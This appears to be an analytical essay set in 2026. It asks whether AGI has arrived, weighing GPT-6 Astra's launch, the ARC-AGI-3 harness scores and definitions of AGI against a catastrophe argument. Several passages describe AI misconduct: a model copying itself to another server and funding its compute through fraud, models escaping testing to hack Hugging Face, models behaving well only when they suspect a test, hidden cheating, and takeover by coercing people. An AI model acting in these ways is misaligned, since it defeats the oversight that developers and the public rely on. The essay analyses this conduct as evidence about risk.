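Maudlin also used an old thought experiment, a table that lists a good reply to every possible message. Such a table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. It would need far more entries than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the visible universe, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Good answers therefore don't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues only need intelligence to be the best explanation for them. A language model is far too small to store all its answers in advance, so it must work many of them out, and the dispute is over whether to call that intelligence.

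The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, says that computers can only simulate intelligence, just as stage magicians can only simulate magic, because their methods aren't of the right kind to do more. A commenter on his blog replied that if computers could do any job, or invent technologies that wiped out humanity, the consequences would be the same whether or not their intelligence was genuine. The commenter is right about catastrophe, because a successful plan to take over a power station does the same harm whether the intelligence behind it is genuine or simulated.

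Still, how a system reaches its answers matters for predicting what it will do next. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Looking only at the easy cases would have hidden this difference, and the same problem affects the evidence about alignment.

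### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

*Turing cycles*, a short blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues begin by discussing general intelligence but slip into calling it AGI. The post argues that because people often use "AGI" interchangeably with "superintelligence", the word brings to mind science-fiction androids such as C-3PO and Commander Data, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. The post adds that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense but not in another.

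This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' argument about intelligence, which they could have made without the term "AGI". But it matters more to arguments about catastrophe than the dispute over black boxes, because it makes it easy for readers to confuse the weak sense of AGI with the strong one.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) judges one claim that AGI has arrived against several kinds of definition and shows how much the result depends on which is used. Definitions based on performance can support the claim if someone picks favourable tasks. Economic definitions leave it undecided without evidence that AI has widely replaced labour, and definitions based on how well a system acquires new skills don't support it. The claim also doesn't address autonomy. The paper concludes that nobody can settle whether the claim is true or false until the people making it specify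 which definition, tasks and comparison group they mean.

### Toner's four milestones

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, would rather stop using the term AGI. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single definition. This did no harm while AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, because the term still indicated a general direction. By 2026, AI had met some people's definitions but not others'. One person might mean o3 with a few tools and another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and they could talk for some time before noticing the difference. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022.

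When people say that everything will change after AGI, she wants them to name the specific development that would change things and explain why it would. She suggests four such developments.

| Milestone | Change it could bring | Reached by late 2026? | Part of the catastrophe argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does all AI research itself | An intelligence explosion | No | The bridging premise, and through it the first premise |
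| AI is as adaptable as people | Huge and permanent job losses | No | The first premise, in part |
| AI is self-sufficient | AI could dispense with people | No | The third premise |
| AI is conscious or otherwise matters morally | A radical change in how people treat AI | Nobody knows how to tell | None |

Toner doesn't give exact tests, but some are fairly easy to think of. If AI had fully taken over AI research, a company could send its researchers home for six months without slowing progress. OpenAI's researchers were still working alongside their agents in September 2026. An AI as adaptable as people would pick up an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee does. In January, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which is why they did worse on long, open-ended projects than on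 single tasks.

None of the four milestones concerns what an AI wants, which is the subject of the second premise. A company could reach the first three whether its AI was perfectly loyal or waiting for a chance to get rid of its owners. People could use the milestones to recognize when the AI's aims had begun to matter a great deal, but they would need other evidence to find out what those aims were.

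### A population of AIs that doesn't need people

Cotra developed the idea of self-sufficiency most fully, in response to the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument was very interesting. She proposed asking instead when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of those systems indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

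To reach this milestone, AIs would first have to keep themselves running, with robots to repair power stations and data centres. Then they would have to grow, which they could do for a while by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. Over the long run they would have to replace materials that ran out and cope with pollution from their own factories. Cotra thought it clear that the AI of January 2026 couldn't do this.

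The standard is strict because a single gap can be fatal. If AIs could do everything in their supply chain except make new chips, and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would be gone in about six and a half years, and the AI population would eventually die out. By contrast, a chatbot that does 99% of human mental tasks well would be AGI under nearly any definition in the weak sense.

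It also depends on what people let AI do. If AI were able to build power stations but humans still built them all, the AIs might not get enough robots working in time after the humans died. Cotra regards this as an advantage of her definition. She expects companies throughout the chip industry to automate within a couple of years of being able to. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably expect a much longer delay. The disagreement is now about something people can observe, such as how many workers a chip factory employs.

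Self-sufficiency matters to the third premise because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors made the same point in 2023 as a reason not to worry. Cotra uses it to identify what people could watch for, writing that a model trying to take over would be taking steps towards self-sufficiency.

But AI could do terrible harm without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, by manipulating or coercing them. The argument about extinction also holds only if the AIs care about surviving and judge their situation correctly. It doesn't cover an AI that miscalculates, or people who use AI to design a virus. Cotra says developers certainly shouldn't wait for a self-sufficient population of AIs before putting safeguards in place.

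A commenter on Worley's post suggested a threshold that AI might reach much sooner. To reach it, a model would have to copy itself onto another server and make enough money, perhaps by fraud, to pay for its own computing. The commenter thought no model was close in February 2026, because models couldn't work for long enough without help and didn't keep learning. A model that reached this threshold would have escaped its developer but would still need people to run the server and the power grid. That would be a serious warning about the third premise, but it would still be a long way from a population of AIs that could outlive us.

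Cotra thought a self-sufficient population of AIs was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She guessed that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debated it with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thought AIs might never become self-sufficient. They discussed how capable humanoid robots are and how much industry relies on tacit knowledge, which workers have but don't write down. If AIs never become self-sufficient, AI that wants to survive will always have a reason to keep some people alive, though it needn't leave them in charge.

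### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had proposed another approach a year earlier. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) has AGI stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and sees the danger in systems with a high degree of all three. A system with only some of them is much easier to control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for questions is general and fairly intelligent but hardly autonomous. In these terms, Chen and colleagues argued that AI had generality and intelligence, and said that autonomy wasn't needed.

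He defines full AGI as AI that can do essentially all human mental work at least as well as top experts, and can learn new skills and apply them in new fields. He acknowledges that no single person can do that, so full AGI resembles a large group of experts more than one human. He also defines two lower levels: weak AGI, which performs at an average human level, and partial AGI, which does most tasks as well as an expert and has significant but limited autonomy. In March 2025 he put models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 at the weak level and said that autonomy was lagging. Agents had become much more independent by late 2026, but they still weren't as good as top experts at everything, so AI had not reached full AGI.

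Aguirre's proposal bears on more of the catastrophe argument than the others. Intelligence and generality at that level would satisfy the first premise. Autonomy is necessary for the second and third, but it isn't sufficient for the second, because an autonomous system may have good aims. Aguirre accepts this but doubts that it would save us, since he thinks nobody could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

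Aguirre also wants to use the definition to assign liability. Developers who combine all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they weren't careless, while those who leave one out would get legal protection. This would reward companies for building what he calls tool AI. Regulators would need to measure each property and set a limit for it, and autonomy would be the hardest to measure. A developer might sell a system that only answers questions, and a customer could then make it autonomous with a few lines of code.

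## September 2026: OpenAI and Nvidia say AGI is here

AI companies kept using the term "AGI" despite Toner's and Aguirre's proposals. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software through the screen, much as a person does. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI showed reporters a video of Astra laying out a legal contract and making a 3D game while also looking for food and reserving a tennis court.

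Brockman hedged on whether AGI had arrived. He told reporters that he personally thought "we're there" but left it "up to the reader to decide", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. He had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces, according to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026).

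A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, a reference to a former clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term which OpenAI could now use without consequence. Brockman's answer also makes the claim hard to check, because people can't argue from evidence about whether a system satisfies a spiritual concept. They can at least do so for the standard in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most paid work.

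Altman had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast shortly before the launch, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But in July he had said that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. On 30 August the Japanese site Ledge.ai reported in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. That suggests he didn't think Astra was AGI, although Brockman thought it might be.

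### Huang's post

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September, "AGI has arrived." Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reprints the rest of the post, in which Huang congratulates OpenAI, mentions the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips it used to train Astra, and promises 400,000 more.

Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI", Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* At that time, according to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Unless he had since raised his standard for AGI, his September claim could hardly describe a new achievement.

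Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was also replying to the head of Crusoe, which built the data centre where OpenAI trained Astra. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but his post gives no reason to believe it beyond his word. The number of chips shows how much OpenAI spent, and the four years from ChatGPT to Astra show how quickly it released models, but neither shows what Astra can do.

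Neither man named a test that Astra had passed to qualify as AGI. The Next Web associates Brockman's claim with OpenAI's shorter definition, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't include a test either. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for safety. These two declarations fit that view well, because Brockman and Huang would have had the same reasons to make them whether or not the catastrophe argument was sound.

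OpenAI also said that day that Astra was its first model for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training. This matters more than the AGI claim, and Siegler thought that this kind of work, if it accelerated, would arguably be far more important than declaring AGI. It bears directly on the bridging premise, that superintelligence soon follows human-level AI, because that would require AI to take over developing its successors. Supervising part of a training run is still a long way from doing all of the research.

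The declarations could also distort the evidence by changing the date from which people count. Hypothesis A is that a takeoff or disaster soon follows broadly competent AI. By late 2026, more than three years had passed without either if AGI arrived with the language models of 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held, but only three months if it arrived with Astra. Anyone who wants to count that time as evidence against hypothesis A has to choose one date and keep to it.

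### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark that Brockman and OpenAI promoted most was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

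The gap comes from the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes back its moves. The model plays through a long series of separate requests. Between requests, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write for itself. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses earlier parts of the conversation when it gets too long. If Astra works out on its twelfth move that a door opens only from the left but doesn't write this down, it may have to discover it again on the thirtieth move in the standard harness.

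ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (notes only) | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

When Astra could keep its reasoning, the level of reasoning effort had little effect on its results. This suggests that it failed in the standard harness mostly because it lost what it had worked out, rather than because the games were too hard.

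Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this fairer comparison, and in it The Next Web acknowledges that its own earlier coverage had made the mistake. OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which Sol solved all six levels of a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

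Which score is fairer depends on the question. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under them. But human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI says its settings better match how models perform in real use. The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do for a customer.

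Brockman took a similar view of memory in general when his Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. He answered that it didn't matter whether a system stored what it learned in the model itself or in a file of notes, and that notes had worked surprisingly well. In 2023, Bubeck gave the lack of lasting memory as one reason for not calling GPT-4 AGI in capital letters, so developers have narrowed one of the gaps he saw. ARC-AGI-3 tests memory only within a single game, though, whereas an employee has to remember things for months.

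ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", despite Astra's score of 99.9%. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. An AI that can't do a task people find easy falls short of AGI by ARC Prize's definition, but an AI that can do it may still fail at something else. In April 2025, o3's score of 3% on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, was a good objection to Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. Astra scored 95% on that version, so the same objection doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't prove that Astra is AGI.

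Still, the result shows more than good exam marks would. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people. Working out an unstated goal and planning towards it in unfamiliar surroundings is closer to AGI in the strong sense than writing a short essay for Cowen about the art market. The result is progress towards the first premise of the catastrophe argument, that AI will surpass people at things like planning, but it is little evidence about the second, because the games supply the goals and the goals last only as long as the game.

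### What remained untested

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists and that Astra had no direct results for several proposed aspects of general intelligence. The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's test of conversation and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it.

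Other proposed tests can't be run on a computer alone. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Astra operates software, so somebody would first have to connect it to a robot, and the robot might then be the cause of a failure. Nils Nilsson's employment test needs evidence about what share of human jobs a machine can do acceptably, which nobody could have gathered within a week of the launch.

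OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports uneven benchmark scores. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which test practical work on a computer. OpenAI doesn't say how well people would do on the last two, so those scores can't show whether Astra outperforms humans. They give little support to the claim that Astra met the charter's definition of AGI.

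In the same post, three of Anthropic's models rank ahead of Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 65.7 to Astra's 61.2. If breadth made Astra AGI, those models would seem to qualify too. Brockman's remark that AGI might have arrived with the previous model is compatible with models other than Astra qualifying, but Huang's post is not.

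Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus preferred a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027. They said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Seven of the tasks are things that many skilled people can do, at least one at a time:

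- follow a new film well enough to explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

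The other three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human help. An AI needs eight, so it has to complete at least one of these three even if it completes all the others.

Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objected that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had made the same charge against the Noema essay in 2023. The first objection is fair, since very few people could do any of the last three tasks. Chen and colleagues left revolutionary discovery out of their definition for that reason. But Marcus and Brundage had agreed on the list long before Astra existed, so Marcus didn't invent a harder test to exclude it.

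Two results are relevant to the bet, but neither would settle it. ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence on the video game task, though its games are small and self-contained. Astra had put one very famous proof into a form that a computer could check, but the task on the list covers proofs of every kind.

### The model behind Astra

That proof was OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which it published on 8 September. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

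An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society concludes that Astra doesn't necessarily have abilities that several systems showed together. The proof is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI could build, but only weak evidence for Brockman's and Huang's claims, which were about the model on sale.

Astra had its own results in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The result is new by any ordinary standard, which makes it hard to defend the claim that language models only repeat what they have read.

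The stronger model also limits what outsiders can learn from an uneventful arrival. Millions of people can use Astra, the public model, and journalists will probably hear about it if something goes badly wrong. Only OpenAI's staff see most of what an internal model does. If Astra causes no disaster, that is evidence about Astra, but weaker evidence about a more capable model that has been used for less time and that fewer people have observed. A takeoff, if one came, would probably begin with the internal model, because companies use their internal models for AI research.

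### What researchers said

Ben Goertzel, who helped to spread the term AGI in the 2000s, had been using Astra. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Goertzel found that he could do everything Astra did for him, though more slowly, and that it lacked a creative spark. This doesn't mean Astra could do everything Goertzel can. For the catastrophe argument, speed could partly make up for the lack of creativity, because thousands of copies that each do ordinary expert work very quickly might outdo people at a large project, such as searching every company's software for security flaws.

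Blaise Agüera y Arcas thought AGI had arrived before the announcement. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. Predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world, and he thinks a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. Musser points out that people are different, since some who lose language to brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly. On his view, Astra was more skilful than the models of 2023 but not general in any new sense. He also complained that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence.

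Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thought that today's models did not qualify. He said that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason better. This standard concerns how a system gets its abilities, so a system could fail it and still do most people's jobs. But it has some bearing on the third premise, that the machines could prevail. An AI that needs a large data centre depends on the people who run it, while a compact one that learned quickly could run in many more places and would be harder to switch off.

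Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thought there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". Walsh was denying that Astra had matched *all* human mental abilities, which is a higher standard than the "almost all" that Chen and colleagues used. Even if Walsh is right, Astra could still be dangerous, because an AI doesn't need every skill of an eight-year-old to break into a power company's computers.

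Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions. Which work counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's definition contains a value judgement. A nurse's work doesn't become less intelligent if her pay falls. Johnson also asked which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at what tasks, and with which tools. The two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why the choice of tools matters. She didn't think Astra had achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to reject Huang's announcement, and an equally good reason not to announce that AGI hasn't arrived.

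### "Super Intelligence"

The term "superintelligence" is losing its meaning too, which makes it a less useful substitute for "AGI" in arguments about catastrophe. On 29 September 2026, an American executive order directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The order didn't change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in "What's In A Name?" in November. A program that helps an agency sort its letters could therefore be called "Super Intelligence" in an official document, though it is nothing like the superintelligence that Bostrom described.

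The order would rename AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the software's abilities or aims. The renaming has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a government could rename AI just as easily whether or not the catastrophe argument was sound. If agencies then used "Super Intelligence" every day for a year and nothing terrible happened, that would be evidence about the systems they actually used, just as it would have been under the old name. The new name would not make it evidence that Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence.

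The new name also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier calculation, someone who treated every fear of AI as a single view wrongly lowered their estimate of the risk from 30% to 8%. Repeating the mistake after the uneventful arrival of "Super Intelligence" would lower it to below 2%, even though no more capable system had appeared.

It could also make an old warning look like a retreat. Someone who has warned about superintelligence since 2014 may now have to say "superintelligence in Bostrom's sense" or find another word, which will sound like an excuse to a new reader. People who warned of catastrophe were partly to blame for the confusion over "AGI", but it was the government that changed the meaning of "superintelligence".

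Others kept using the word in the strong sense. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Their proposal makes sense only for systems far more capable than a program that sorts letters. To carry it out, companies would have to define each step by what a system can do, such as AI research without people, and agree on how to test for it.

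## Autumn 2026: whether the arrival has been benign

If Brockman and Huang were right that AGI had arrived, an optimist could argue that it had arrived harmlessly and that the warnings about it were therefore wrong. This argument requires "AGI" to mean the same thing in the warnings and the announcements, and it also requires the arrival to have been benign. "Benign" can mean at least four things here: no catastrophe has happened, people have done little serious harm with AI, the models themselves haven't behaved dangerously, or the economy has carried on much as before. By December 2026 the first claim was true, the second was getting hard to defend, and the third was false. The fourth, even if true, is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

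They also bear on different hypotheses. Hypothesis A was that a takeoff or disaster would soon follow AI with human-level breadth. Hypothesis B was that disaster would follow by default, but only from AI that doesn't need people or can defeat them.

| Reading of "benign" | Bears on | What would count as a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophe | A, and hardly at all on B | Accidents that stop short of disaster mainly by luck |
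| Little serious misuse | Neither directly | Attacks that good security can't stop, or beginners doing what used to take experts |
| No dangerous conduct by models | Mainly B | Harmful acts that nobody asked for, or more concealment as models improve |
| Little economic upheaval | Neither directly | AI companies that keep progressing without their researchers |

### No catastrophe

The earlier calculation already includes the absence of a catastrophe, which cut A from 10% to about 2% and left B almost unchanged. Calling the same quiet years benign adds no new evidence, so they can't be counted again.

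A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is small or fairly large. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% a year, three years would pass without one about 73% of the time. If it were 1% a year, that would happen about 97% of the time. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower figure by only about 4 to 3.

We can learn more from near misses because they should be more common than catastrophes. If they happen ten times as often, three years without one would favour the lower risk by about 15 to 1. So someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to look at smaller incidents, provided the causes are similar.

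### Misuse

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers had taken programs that security teams use to test their own defences and combined them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These programs work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

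This is reassuring about how inventive AI-assisted attackers were in 2026, but less so about how much harm they could do, because familiar methods can do more harm when attackers can use them on many more targets. A November FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. It also warns that the software lets people with very little technical skill attack many targets at once.

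The FBI issued a broader warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The title of the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses the executive order's new name for AI, but the attackers used language models, not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

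It is hard to measure harm from the FBI's warning. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't say which American agencies the attackers had targeted, though the country's cybersecurity agency said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the warning gives no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

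AI was also helping people find flaws in software. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October. When the article appeared on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC reported its "marked rise" in attacks three weeks later, but the two statements may be about different things, since many attacks can use the same flaw.

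Even if attackers exploit a steady share of the known flaws, the number they exploit can grow. If that share is 1%, and people find 100,000 flaws in a year instead of 50,000, attackers exploit 1,000 instead of 500. These counts don't measure damage, though. Defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, so the counts could keep rising while software became safer.

A week after the NCSC said that attackers had shown nothing new, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw in it. The two posts are consistent, because the first was about what criminals were doing with the tools they had and the second was about what the best models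 could do. If criminals get models that capable before defenders have prepared, the November finding that ordinary precautions stop nearly everything may no longer hold.

People worry about biology for a different reason, which is that a single release of a dangerous virus could be irreversible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, which Cowen had called AGI that April.

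Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. The researchers had the companies' safety filters turned off, so they can't explain the result. It's more likely that the models gave wrong answers that beginners couldn't recognise, and that some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

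The trial is weaker evidence of safety than "no significant difference" suggests. So few people finished that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

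So mid-2025 models probably helped beginners only a little. The trial doesn't show how much later models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. A repeat with late-2026 models would give a clear warning if beginners often finished with AI but rarely without it.

Misuse doesn't bear directly on A or B, because people supply the aims. The NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Still, the attacks are relevant to the third premise of the catastrophe argument, that machines could prevail if people resisted, because an AI with dangerous aims of its own could exploit the same old, unfixed weaknesses that criminals were using in 2026.

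### Conduct

The strongest evidence against a benign arrival comes from July 2026, when OpenAI said that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and, on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

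Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already led people to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. But a benchmark of hacking skill measures what a model can do when asked. The new information was about conduct, because models had attacked an outside company when nobody had asked them to.

How much this supports B depends on why the models did it. A model that breaks a rule because the rule stops it from finishing its task has a serious fault, but it may not seek power once the task is over. A model that was trying to escape its developers permanently would be much closer to the system in the catastrophe argument. The harm to the affected company is the same in both cases, but only the second model has the lasting aims that the argument's second premise requires.

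The incident also affects the earlier objection that, if B were true, weak systems would already show clear signs of trouble. Anyone who accepts this has to accept that signs of trouble favour B. Suppose an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening by late 2026 if B was true and a 40% chance if neither hypothesis was. A clean record would then have multiplied the odds of B against "neither" by two thirds, while the incident multiplies them by one and a half, raising them from 0.28 to about 0.42 on the earlier figures. These percentages are guesses. A sceptic could reasonably say that accidents of this size are about equally likely either way, but then neither the incident nor a clean record would count as evidence.

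Good results in later tests would be weaker evidence of alignment if the model suspected that it was being tested, because good behaviour is strong evidence only when a misaligned model would probably have misbehaved. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, then 1,000 tests include only about 50 in which it might misbehave, and it has an 8% chance of passing all 1,000. If it never suspected a test, it would almost certainly fail at least one.

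A more hopeful possibility is that a model suspects it is being tested just as much in ordinary use, which would give it the same reason to behave well there. That would protect people for as long as the model couldn't tell tests from ordinary use, but relying on this is uncomfortable because a more capable model might be able to.

Cheating on a task is a different fault from seeking power, but even a model that cheated only 1% of the time would do so about 10,000 times in a million tasks with similar incentives. If a later model's measured rate was near zero, it might have stopped cheating or become better at concealing it.

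### The economy

Altman predicted a calm economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption would also lead us to expect one. Surveys could also make the economy look calmer than it is. If a survey asks companies only whether AI has affected their profits, a rise of a tenth of a percent counts the same as a doubling. If it asks only whether they use AI, a company that uses it to edit emails counts the same as one that has reorganized around AI agents. Even so, if AI had replaced most office workers, it would be obvious without a survey.

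Economic calm has almost no bearing on B, which concerns what a very capable AI would do, not how many firms buy a weaker one. It bears on A only indirectly, because it rules out a takeoff that has already transformed the economy but not one that has just begun inside an AI company. The relevant economic warning sign would be an AI company no longer needing its own researchers.

### The models that the public doesn't see

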